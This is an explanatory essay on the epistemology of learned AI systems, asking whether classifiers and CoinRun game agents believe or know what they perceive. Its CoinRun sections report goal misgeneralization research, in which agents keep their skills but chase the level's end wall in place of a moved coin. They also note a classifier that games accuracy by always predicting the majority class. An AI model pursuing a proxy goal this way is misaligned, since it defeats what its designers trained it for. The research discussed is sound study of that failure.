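# Whether learned AI systems know what they perceive

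## What it means for a learned system to believe and to know

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by training on data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems interpret camera images, medical scans, game screens and vehicle sensor data, and their outputs concern what is in front of them, for example that a scan shows pneumonia or that a door is open. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long asked when a person who looks at something and forms a true belief about it thereby knows it. With a machine, it is unclear whether the output expresses a belief in the first place. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the current dispute over language models, which are programs that learn to continue text, to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Disagreement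 about the nature of knowledge further complicates the question of whether learned systems know what they perceive.

### From an image to a belief

A camera above a parking bay, for example, records each picture as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. The first layer of a neural network, the usual kind of learned system, multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The results go into a second layer, which does the same with its own weights, and so on, often through dozens of layers. The last layer produces one score for "occupied" and one for "empty", and a final formula turns the two scores into shares that add up to one. If "occupied" gets 0.93, a red light comes on over the bay.

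Training sets the network's weights automatically, starting from random values and using a large set of photographs that people have labelled. For each photograph, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the label, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the weights are fixed, so the same picture always yields the same scores. A language model is trained in the same way, but it takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Training favours weights that give right answers on the training examples, regardless of which features of the examples the network uses to reach them.

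A perceptual belief, here, is a state of a system that sensory input produces, that represents the surroundings in some way, and that guides what the system says or does. The network's output of 0.93 is a candidate because light from the bay produces it, it represents a car as being there, and it switches on the lamp. Philosophers disagree about how much a state must do to count as a belief, but we can assume for now that this one qualifies.

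A driver who sees the red light and drives on also has a belief. Hers is a user's belief, meaning one that a person forms by accepting a system's output. It has the same content as the network's belief but different causes. The network's belief is caused by the bay, by way of the lens and the weights, while the driver's is caused by the lamp, by way of her eyes and her trust in the sign. If an electrician has crossed the wires, the network can be right while the driver is wrong. If the lens is filthy but the driver can see the parked car through her windscreen, she may know what the network does not. Much of what philosophers have written about AI and knowledge concerns users' beliefs, and an argument about those needs a further step before it shows anything about the network's.

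### Why true belief is not enough

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* opens with a case from Bertrand Russell (1948). A woman sees a clock that reads twelve and comes to believe that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she does not know the time, because she is right by luck. A learned system can also be right by luck. If the video feed from the parking bay freezes on a frame with a car in it, and a car happens to be there now, the network's output is true by luck even though it processes the frame without a fault.

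An old tradition held that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples, and the philosopher Robert Nozick later gave a similar one. Two people are in Nozick's office. He has excellent evidence that the first owns a Ford, so he concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. The first person no longer owns one, but the second, a stranger, does. Nozick's belief is true and justified, but it is not knowledge.

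Some philosophers responded by asking for better justification. Others looked at the connection between the belief and the fact, and most of these dropped the demand for justification along the way. Their accounts are the natural ones to try on machines, because such a connection can hold whether or not the believer could offer a reason for what it believes. (Some philosophers think that knowledge takes the ability to reflect on one's reasons, and they will find these accounts too generous from the start.)

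### Reliability

The plainest connection of this kind is a good track record. Alvin Goldman is the most influential defender of the idea, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* traces back to a remark by F.P. Ramsey in 1931. In its simplest form, a believer S knows that p if p is true, S believes p, and the method M that produced the belief is reliable. Over a stated range of situations C:

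reliability of M in C = (true beliefs that M produces in C) ÷ (all beliefs that M produces in C)

Reliabilists want this ratio to be high, usually without naming a figure, but they differ over which beliefs to count. Global reliability covers everything M has to judge, which for a car-park network means all the bays. Local reliability concerns one proposition, such as "bay 12 is occupied". If a pillar hides half of bay 12, the network can be highly reliable overall but unreliable about that bay. Nozick required only local reliability, while Goldman, in a 1986 book, required both.

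The process that forms a belief always belongs to many types at once. The woman was using her eyes, reading a clock, and reading a stopped clock, and these types differ greatly in how often they produce true beliefs. Reliabilists must say which type counts, and no answer to this "generality problem" has won wide acceptance.

In an earlier paper, *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) emphasized that a believer must be able to tell one state of affairs from another. He wrote that a reliable mechanism must also produce true beliefs, or at least hold back false ones, in relevant situations that did not occur. Suppose Sam sees Judy and correctly takes her for Judy, but she has an identical twin, Trudy, who might well have walked by instead. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he does not know that he is seeing Judy, even though he is right. If he regularly tells the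 twins apart, he may know, and Goldman allows that he may have no idea which cues he uses. This matters for networks because they can seldom explain which cues they use either. Goldman left open whether there is a correct list of the possibilities a believer must be able to rule out.

### Sensitivity and adherence

Nozick turned the question about the twins into a definition of knowledge. In *Knowledge and Scepticism* (1988), a chapter abridged from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, he requires that p be true and that S believe it, and adds two conditions: if p were not true, S would not believe it, and if p were true, S would. Such "if … would" statements concern only situations close to the actual one. To find out whether Sam would still believe he sees Judy if it were false, one imagines the smallest change that makes it false, such as her sister going out instead, rather than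 a world of holograms.

The conditions need a reference to the method, and Nozick's own example shows why. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Yet surely she knows he is well when he is standing in front of her. What counts is what she would believe if she used the same method, looking at him, and he were ill. Write U for "S uses M to settle whether p", B for "S believes p by M", and an arrow for "if it were so that …, it would be so that …". Then:

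sensitivity: (not-p and U) → not-B

adherence: (p and U) → B

When a true belief meets both conditions, it "tracks the truth", in Nozick's phrase, and on his account this is what knowing is.

Nozick uses two cases to show that adherence is not redundant, even though p is already true and S already believes it. In the first, scientists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank and make him believe that he is in a tank. His belief is true, and it is sensitive because nobody would be giving him that belief outside the tank. But the scientists could as easily have made him believe he was not in one. In the second, which comes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report a dictator's death, and then all the media falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the truth. Nozick says this person does not know the dictator is dead, because he would have changed his mind like everyone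 else if he had heard the denials. A network can fail in a similar way if it detects a grey car only because the sun has caught its bumper. A minute later, with the same car in the same place, it would output "empty".

Because Nozick's account requires sensitivity for knowledge, it implies that a believer can know one thing and fail to know another that plainly follows from it. If a car is standing in the bay, it follows that nobody has covered an empty bay with a life-size photograph of a car. The network's belief that a car is there can be sensitive, because on an ordinary day the bay would be empty if the car were gone. Suppose the network also infers that there is no such photograph. That belief is insensitive, because a good enough photograph would leave the network's states unchanged. Nozick accepted this consequence, in its usual form about hands and brains in vats, but many of his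 readers did not.

Ordinary expectations are also a problem for the view that knowledge must be sensitive. Ernest Sosa describes someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it will reach the basement. He would believe this even if the bag were going to snag on the way, so his belief is insensitive, but most people would say that he knows where the rubbish is going.

### Safety

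Sosa's remedy was to reverse the direction of the condition:

safety: B → p

Safety requires that if S were to believe p by M, p would be true. This is not equivalent to sensitivity, because conditionals about what would have happened do not follow the rule in ordinary logic that "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". In David Lewis's example, Boris and Olga are invited to a party. It may be true that if Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but false that if Olga had stayed at home, Boris would have too, because he would gladly have gone without her. Sensitivity and safety can therefore give different verdicts on the same belief. The man at the chute has a safe belief, provided that bags do not easily snag in his building. The woman at the stopped clock has an unsafe one, because if she had glanced at it a few minutes earlier, the same method would have given her a false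 belief about the time.

Three philosophers did most to develop the idea of safety, and they differ in how strict they are. Sosa's original formulation allows no false belief in p by method M in any close situation. Timothy Williamson is equally strict about close situations, but he also rules out false beliefs formed by methods similar to M and false beliefs in propositions similar to p. He argues that we cannot say which situations are close without already relying on judgements about who knows what, so he thinks safety helps us understand knowledge but cannot serve as a test for it. Duncan Pritchard requires the belief to be true in all very close situations where S forms it in the same way, and in most of those slightly further off.

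John Greco's comparison of a rubbish chute with a lottery shows how hard it is to decide how much error safety should tolerate. Most people think that someone holding one of ten million lottery tickets does not know, before the draw, that it will lose. Safety can explain this only if it forbids even very rare errors. But bags do sometimes snag in chutes, so a rule that strict threatens to imply that someone who drops a bag down a chute does not know where it will end up. Pritchard replies that this depends on the chute, and that if the bag could easily have snagged, perhaps the person does not know. The same problem arises for any classifier with a small error rate. An error rate of one in ten thousand does not by itself determine whether an error is a remote possibility or a close one.

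### A bay that is nearly always full

Suppose a parking bay is occupied on 98 days in 100, and two devices report on it once a day. One is a box whose display always reads "occupied". The other is a working camera with a network behind it, right 95% of the time on full days and on empty days alike. Over 1,000 days, 980 of them full and 20 empty, the expected results are these:

| | Box | Camera |
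|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 980 | 950 |
| Reports of "occupied" | 1,000, of which 980 true | 932, of which 931 true |
| Reports of "empty" | none | 68, of which 19 true |

The box is more reliable overall, at 98% against the camera's 95%. But it fails the test of sensitivity every day, including the 980 days on which it is right, because it would have displayed "occupied" even if the bay had been empty. The camera's reports normally change with the facts. The box does meet the test of adherence, since it reads "occupied" whenever there is a car, while the camera misses 49 of the 980 cars.

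The box has no sensor, so by the definition above it has no perceptual beliefs. But a trained network can come to behave exactly like it. If 98% of the training photographs show a car, a network that outputs "occupied" for every picture gets 98% of them right, and anyone who looks only at that score will think it is the better product.

Sensitivity is a property of one belief on one occasion, so the camera's 95% accuracy, which is an average over many reports, doesn't show whether a particular report is sensitive. If all the camera's mistakes come from low evening sun, its noon reports may be sensitive even though its evening reports are not.

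In the bottom row of the table, the camera's reports of "empty" are right only 28% of the time, because the bay is full on so many days that even occasional errors outnumber the correct reports. A reliabilist who assesses these reports separately will deny that the camera knows the bay is empty even when it is. Nozick would ask whether the camera would still have reported "empty" on that occasion if a car had been there. Usually it would not have, so a true report of "empty" may pass his test even though most such reports are false. Which verdict is right depends on whether a believer's failures on other occasions can prevent it from knowing on this one, and the two accounts disagree about that.

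Safety gives a less clear result. Suppose the bay is full and the always-"occupied" network is right. If the car's owner nearly drove to work that morning, the belief could easily have been false, so it is unsafe. If the car has been wheel-clamped there for a month, the bay could not easily have been empty, so the belief is safe, even though nothing in the picture influenced it. Sosa saw this problem and added that a safe belief must rest on a reliable indication. Kelly Becker argues that safety alone does not rule out this kind of luck, in which a bad method happens to be harmless. Williamson's broader condition helps in some cases. If the same network also watches the neighbouring bays, where cars come and go, it could easily have formed a false belief about one of them by the same method, and that counts against its belief about this bay.

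These verdicts about the camera and the box do not settle whether the driver knows. Suppose she has two parking apps on her phone, one connected to the camera and the other to the box, and opens one at random. At noon today she opens the camera's app, and its report is true. The camera's belief is as good as ever, but whether hers counts as knowledge is much more doubtful, because she could easily have opened the other app and would have accepted whatever it displayed. Conversely, a person may know something that the system does not. An attendant who has watched the bay for years knows that it is nearly always full, and can learn nothing new from the box.

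### Whether a machine can know anything

The discussion so far has assumed that a camera and its network can know things. David Armstrong, whose 1973 theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, compared a belief that counts as knowledge to the reading of a reliable thermometer, because laws of nature tie both to the facts. He meant the comparison to explain human knowledge, but it also gives a reason to doubt that reliability is enough for knowledge, since few people would say that a thermometer knows how warm the room is. Its readings are reliable, sensitive and safe, but it seems to have no beliefs.

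L.A. Paul, a philosopher, and Ilker Yildirim, a cognitive scientist, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists in having certain abilities, such as producing apt answers across a range of tasks. They distinguish this from "worldly" knowledge, the ordinary human kind, which draws on a structured mental model of things and their causes. They think a language model may recover some worldly knowledge too. How much it recovers would depend on an implicit trade-off between the demands of a task and the resources needed to maintain a model of the world.

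Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything* (2024), reject both halves of the proposal. They write that maps do not know the way home and an abacus has no skill at arithmetic; the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use such tools. They add that predicting something, however well, is not the same as understanding its causes. Someone who watches green, yellow and red light fall on a wall in a repeating order can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside is producing it. They also object to the term "instrumental knowledge", which in psychology means an animal's learned knowledge of what its own actions bring about, because they deny that language models act at all.

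The point about causes, if sound, counts against worldly knowledge but mostly doesn't affect perceptual knowledge. A person can know that the patch on the wall is green while knowing nothing about traffic lights. The comparison with tools is a more basic objection, because it implies that only the user knows anything. But the camera's output changes when the car leaves, whereas a map stays the same when a road closes, and the accounts of knowledge above all concern that sort of dependence. Something can also be useful to somebody and still know things. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes, with training that people designed, and still sees the kerb. The worry about the thermometer remains, since the system's output may depend on what is there without the system believing anything.

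*Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026), a more recent dissent, locates the intelligence in the humans and denies it to the models. Part of its evidence is an effect it calls overshadowing. When settled discussion of a topic dominates the training text, as with a famous puzzle, a model may give the standard answer to a slightly altered version for which that answer is nonsense. In Nozick's terms, the model's answer is not sensitive, because it stays the same when the facts in the question change. This counts against knowledge in the cases where it happens, but it is a weaker reason to deny that such systems could ever know anything. People also give stock answers to questions they have only half read, and the paper predicts that models will catch up with people on a new puzzle it introduces.

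Another reason to deny that machines know things is that they lack conscious experience, or at least that nobody has shown they have it. In human perception, experience seems to help justify beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) begins with a shopper who consciously sees something yellow and for that reason seems entitled to believe that a lemon is there. One can argue that some beliefs must be justified without help from other beliefs, or justification could never get started; that only conscious experience can justify beliefs this way; and that a being without experience therefore has no justified beliefs, and so no knowledge. A reliabilist will reject the claim that only conscious experience can do this, arguing that an internal state produced by a reliable mechanism can also justify beliefs this way, whether or not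 the state is conscious.

*Can AI Know?* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the traditional analysis of knowledge must also accept that an AI system without conscious experience might know things, because the analysis requires only truth, belief, justification and the absence of Gettier-style luck. Those who find this absurd must add experience to the analysis. The argument is conditional and does not show that any actual system knows anything, but objectors must still explain what experience adds once a belief is true, justified and not lucky. The obvious reply is that belief or justification itself requires experience, so the traditional analysis included it implicitly.

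The choice of definition matters as much as the facts about machines. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro and colleagues, 2024) sets out five definitions that philosophers have defended, and reports a survey of about a hundred philosophers and computer scientists on which they prefer and whether language models can be said to know. Such a survey cannot settle whether professionals use the word correctly, but the list of definitions is helpful. The first defines knowledge as true belief of a suitably strong kind, and the second as justified true belief. The third, from Williamson, treats knowledge as a basic state that cannot be broken down into parts. The fourth, from Linda Zagzebski, makes it a matter of inferring with intellectual virtue, and the fifth counts a belief as knowledge if it helps the believer to predict correctly. The parking camera would do well on the fifth and rather badly on the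 fourth. Three of the five mention belief, and on those three the camera's record of hits and misses matters only if the 0.93 inside its network is a belief.

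## What a coin-seeking game agent believes about its world

It is hard to tell whether the 0.93 inside a parking camera's network is a belief, partly because the network does so little with it. An agent that plays a video game has to choose its moves from what is on its screen, and researchers can alter one part of its network and watch how it plays afterwards. Several such studies use CoinRun, a simple running and jumping game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and a single coin lies at the far right, with lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies in between. Touching an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward is for the coin.

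The agent learns the game by reinforcement learning. It starts with random moves, and training adjusts its weights to make moves that led to reward more likely. Its network takes in a 64-by-64-pixel image of the screen and has two outputs. The "actor" gives a probability for each possible move. The "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to evaluate the actor's moves. After training, the critic's estimate doesn't affect what the agent does.

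### What the network detects

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent for about two billion steps, until it failed only about one level in 200. To find out which things on the screen the network was picking out, they concentrated on the third of its five convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the picture. This third layer holds 32 numbers for each position.

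To measure how much each number contributed to the critic's estimate, they scaled the whole layer up from zero to its actual values in ten steps. At each step they computed how strongly the estimate responded to each number, then added up the results. They did this for a few thousand frames and used a standard technique, non-negative matrix factorization, to find a few recurring patterns in the contributions. Each pattern is a "feature", a direction in the space of the layer's 32 numbers. To find out what a feature detected, they looked at the frames where it was strongest. One feature detected coins, another buzzsaws, and another enemies moving left.

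A feature that lights up when buzzsaws appear might still play no part in dodging them. So the team edited the network to remove a feature. If *a* is the list of 32 numbers at some position and *v* is the feature's direction, the next layer receives

a′ = a − (a·v ÷ v·v) v

which is *a* with everything along *v* taken out. They then ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and counted what killed it:

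| Share of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common without affecting the agent's other skills. But the edited agent still did much better than the original agent playing with invisible buzzsaws. Further edits never made the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without damaging its other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

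The features also misfired. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, once activated the coin feature, and the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The agent's own character, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both lapses were too short to affect the agent's play. A state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it, and these look like mistakes of that kind.

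A network could score highly on its training levels without learning any of this. Networks trained on only 100 levels completed more than 99.9% of those levels but only about 63% of new ones, while networks trained on 100,000 levels completed more than 99% of new ones. In a 100-level network, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left, and it relied on irrelevant background objects. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands something to the degree that it contains an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable prediction. By that measure, a network that has only memorized the scenery of 100 levels understands very little about CoinRun.

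### When the coin moves

The coin in CoinRun always lies next to the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent could do equally well by looking for either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels where the coin lay at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same in altered levels, even though it had a coin feature.

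Such an agent sometimes gets the coin by bumping into it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it was not steering towards the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

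When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often, and more variety helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues ran two more tests that looked at the actor and the critic separately. In the first, they gave the critic 950 frames from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than at other stages, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the second, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked when the character stood just in front of the wall, but the actor, which is part of the same network, kept going right and passed through the wall in all 114 trials.

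They called the failure "goal misgeneralization", in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Under their formal definition, a policy fails in this way if its path is more probable for something pursuing a goal than for an arbitrary rule that maps observations to moves, and if it earns little reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never specifies how little. Later work has mostly tried to fix the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent learned to seek the moved coin by continuing to train on altered levels, without any information about reward there.

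*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to training that maximizes average reward. If levels that separate the coin from the wall are rare, an agent that always runs to the wall loses little reward on average. The paper proposes minimizing the worst regret instead, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. Rare levels then count as much as common ones. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist under approximate training on average reward, but not under approximate training on worst regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the failure than training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the ideal policy.

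### When an inner state counts as a belief

All this concerns the agent's goals and leaves open what it believes. An agent would run past the coin if it sought the coin but wrongly believed it was at the end of the level, or if it sought the end of the level and had no false beliefs. Any series of moves makes sense under some combination of goals and beliefs. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which would be a failure of perception.

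Some philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, hold that believing something consists in stable patterns in what one says and does, whatever is going on inside. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) applies this "superficialist" view to language models choosing between two options, such as two drugs with different ratings for safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model of each system's past choices predicted about 80% of its new ones, but the attribute the system named as decisive matched the one the statistical model identified only 61% of the time. The CoinRun agent doesn't state beliefs in words, so on this view its moves are the only evidence of what it believes. They are fair evidence that it believes in buzzsaws, since it avoids them in thousands of levels it has never seen, but much weaker evidence that it believes anything about coins.

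Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein look at internal states instead, and propose four conditions for treating such a state in a language model as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. The states should be mostly right where one would expect the system to be right (accuracy), and they should fit together logically (coherence). The system should represent the truth of claims in the same way across different subjects (uniformity), and the states should help determine what it does (use). The conditions were meant for systems that handle sentences, but they can be extended to the game agent.

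The buzzsaw feature is largely accurate, since the agent rarely dies on a buzzsaw, and the editing experiment is a very direct test of whether the agent uses it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports similar evidence from networks that predict how the Atari games Breakout and Pong will continue. A simple linear formula could recover the positions of objects from the networks' inner states, and pushing the states along the directions in that formula changed the predictions to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents evidence that agents for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, also use internal representations of concepts to plan ahead.

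Uniformity is harder to establish. In the ordinary game, the feature that detects coins also responds to a white square in the top left corner of the picture, where the game displays the character's speed. White there means running right at full speed. The same direction in the layer therefore means one thing in the corner and another elsewhere. Later layers can use position to separate the two meanings, but the code is hardly uniform. In levels with randomly placed coins, the same kind of search found no feature for coins alone, only features that mix coins with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. These levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the speed display, which may explain part of the difference.

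Coherence requires logical relations, and a feature detector has barely any. It has only one number for whether a buzzsaw is at a given spot, so it can't represent the buzzsaw as both there and not there. The mismatch between the actor and the critic at the permeable wall could be incoherence, but it could equally be two parts of a network with different objectives.

The buzzsaw state qualifies as a perceptual belief, but the critic's forecast of success doesn't, at least after training. The forecast might seem the most belief-like state of all, since it can be wrong and training pushed it towards accuracy. But the actor never uses it during play, although the actor and critic share most of the network's layers.

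### Knowledge as correlation

A much older proposal does without belief altogether. In the 1980s most AI researchers held that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence stating that fact, or can derive one from sentences it stores. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, thought this far too narrow. A CoinRun network stores no sentences, so on that view it would know nothing. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defined knowledge by the correlation between a machine's state and its environment:

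a machine in state s knows p if and only if p is true in every environment state that can occur together with s

They used the definition to design circuits whose knowledge they could prove, starting from single logic gates. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) gave the same definition for systems with many parts and showed that the possible states of knowledge depend on further assumptions, such as whether the parts ever forget.

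What the network knows depends on which environment states "can occur". Suppose first that only ordinary CoinRun levels can. Whenever the end wall is in view, the coin is beside it, so a network whose state registers the wall knows that the coin is there, even if its state doesn't depend on the coin. A worse problem arises if p is "the coin is at the end of the level". This is true in every ordinary level until the character collects the coin, so until then the network knows it in every state it can be in, as would any system controlling the character, even one that received no input from the game.

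If altered levels count as possible, the wall is in view in some of them while the coin is somewhere else, so the state that registers the wall no longer amounts to knowing where the coin is. This is true even while the agent plays an ordinary level with its weights unchanged. One such altered level is enough, because the definition allows no exceptions. The definition resembles a strict version of safety, since both require p to hold wherever the state occurs. But safety covers only close possibilities and applies only to beliefs, while here whoever describes the system chooses the range of possibilities.

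The definition has odd consequences for networks. Each layer of the CoinRun network computes its state from the layer before, so two situations that produce the same state in one layer also produce the same state in every later layer. A later layer can therefore never rule out a possibility that an earlier layer leaves open. On this definition, no layer contains more knowledge than the raw picture, and detecting buzzsaws adds no knowledge and usually loses some.

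The definition also satisfies the logic S5. Contrary to Nozick's account, a machine therefore knows everything that follows from what it knows, including every truth of arithmetic. If it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. But Fagin and colleagues intended the definition for designers reasoning about a system. They call their notion of knowledge "external" because a component cannot answer questions based on it.

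That suggests a different reading, in which the definition specifies what a user could learn from the machine's state. An engineer who knows which situations can occur, and sees that the network is in state s, can conclude that p. The definition also describes what the machine knows only if the machine itself uses the correlation.

### Information that nobody uses

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, met the same difficulty when he approached the question through physics. He wanted to be able to test any physical system for a build-up of knowledge without first deciding which of its parts are agents or computers. His practical worry was AI systems that learn more than their makers expect. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of online posts, Flint (2021) examines four definitions and finds counterexamples to all of them.

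The simplest is that knowledge is resemblance, as between a map and a coast. But a map in a computer's memory is a string of zeros and ones that looks nothing like a coast. The next candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

Here H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a state. If X and Y are independent, the mutual information I is zero. Flint imagines a computer that searches a shipping container with a camera and records where an object is. The mutual information between the computer's memory and the object's position goes up, as it should. But light from the object also falls on the computer's metal case and disturbs its atoms in ways that depend on where the object is. The case also gains information about the object, yet it seems absurd to say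 that the case knows where the object is.

One reply is that the trace in the case is fragile. It disappears if we measure a little less precisely or jostle the atoms, while the record in memory survives. Another reply is to accept the conclusion and say that the case does know at the level of atoms, though not as an everyday object. That is consistent, but it counts too much as knowledge for Flint's purpose. He would be alarmed to find that his robot vacuum cleaner had acquired a sophisticated knowledge of human psychology, but much less alarmed to find that it had only recorded videos of people, even if the videos contained all the data needed to build that knowledge.

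The reply about fragile traces points towards his third definition, which counts only information in a system's robust digital states. A video recorder is a counterexample to that definition because it stores far more information than a person who watches the same scene, but can do far less with it.

Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, therefore tries to define knowledge by its effect on action. He compares two computer-driven go-karts. One uses a camera to plan each turn, and the other drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. If someone could swap a right turn for a left one at the last moment, the planner would do worse than if it had approached the left turn normally, because it had already committed to turning right, while the other go-kart would do no worse. Flint proposes measuring an agent's knowledge by how much worse it does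 when suddenly moved into a different environment than if it had been there from the start. Adding a hard drive full of sensor data to the go-kart that hits walls doesn't change its result, so under this test the data stored in a video recorder doesn't count as knowledge.

The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained have no memory, so their moves depend only on the current frame. If someone switched the level halfway through, they would play exactly as if they had been in the new one all along, so by this test they never accumulate any knowledge of the level they are in. Any knowledge they have is in the weights. The test can be applied there too, by treating training as the time spent in the old environment. An agent trained on ordinary levels does worse on altered levels than an agent trained on those levels, so by this measure its training gave it knowledge. But its commitment,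 that running right will lead to the coin, is false in the altered levels. The test measures how far a system depends on the world being a certain way, and a separate check is needed to establish whether the world is that way.

Flint's own counterexample is a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coast and then sinks with it. Nobody acts on the map, but it seems strange to deny that the crew was accumulating knowledge. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Flint's post, replied that people count the map as knowledge because they expect maps to be readable by whoever is around. If so, inspecting the map alone could not settle whether it is knowledge. Another commenter, johnswentworth, suggested treating information as a constraint on action, because an agent that can't tell two situations apart has to act the same way in both. For example, a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of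 iron has to work them the same way.

This last suggestion restates Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition in a form that experiments can test. It asks in which situations a machine acts differently, rather than which situations are compatible with its state. Shah and colleagues ran such a test by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward, so it was making little or no use of whatever information about the coin its inner layers may have held. Making the buzzsaws invisible had a drastic effect. However, an agent that saw the coin perfectly well but had no use for it would also act the same with or without the coin in view.

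### The coin or the wall

Suppose the agent does have a belief when the end of the level comes into view. It could be that the coin is near, or that the end wall is near. It might even be that one or the other is. On ordinary levels these are all true together, so nothing in the training data favours one over another, but they come apart once the coin has moved:

| If the state means | Ordinary level | Wall in view, coin elsewhere |
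|---|---|---|
| "the coin is near" | true | false |
| "the end wall is near" | true | true |
| "the coin or the end wall is near" | true | true |

So whether the agent makes a mistake in the altered level depends on what its internal state represents. The same question arises for a chest X-ray classifier that relies on which hospital the image came from instead of on the lungs.

Fred Dretske gave the best-known answer in terms of information, in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. For him, a signal carries the information that p only if p has probability 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and a lower probability given that knowledge alone. The second condition rules out the brick on the controller, because it was already certain that the coin was at the end of the level, so nothing the brick does can carry that information. But when the agent nears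 the end, the same inner state makes it certain both that the coin is near and that the wall is. When a signal carries several pieces of information, Dretske takes the most specific one as its content. A signal that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, but its content is "square". This rule doesn't help when two facts always occur together and neither includes the other.

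If a state means only what it guarantees, it can never be false. Dretske's solution was that a state's content is fixed by the information it carried while the system was learning. After that, the state can occur without the fact it represents, and so misrepresent. This idea suits networks unusually well because their learning has a definite end. Jerry Fodor objected that the cut-off is arbitrary. Had an altered level come up during training, the wall would have set off the state without a coin, so the state only ever guaranteed that a wall or a coin was near. In agents trained with 2% of coins placed at random, seeing the wall makes it only about 98% likely that the coin is beside it. Dretske's account requires a probability of 1, so a state that responds to the wall in these agents carries information about the wall alone. The account gives a clear answer here, but these agents mostly go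 for the coin, so their behavior wasn't the puzzle to be explained.

Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Dretske in his later work, hold that a state means what it has the function of indicating, and that it gets this function from the selection or learning that produced it. Elliott Sober distinguishes what a process selects from what it selects for, using the example of a toy that sorts balls through holes of decreasing size. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, training in CoinRun may have selected networks that respond to walls, but it selected them for reaching coins, because the reward came from the coin. On this view, the agent's state would mean that the coin is near, and the agent would be mistaken in the altered level.

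This depends on the reward having been given for reaching the coin, a fact that left no mark on the network. The programmers could have rewarded touching the wall instead. Since the coin is right next to the wall, training would have gone almost the same way and could have produced the same weights. Two identical networks would then have different beliefs, one about coins and one about walls, because their training programs rewarded different things. Defenders of the functional view accept this. They think that a heart is for pumping blood because of its history, and that meaning works the same way. If they are right, studying a network alone is not enough to discover what it believes.

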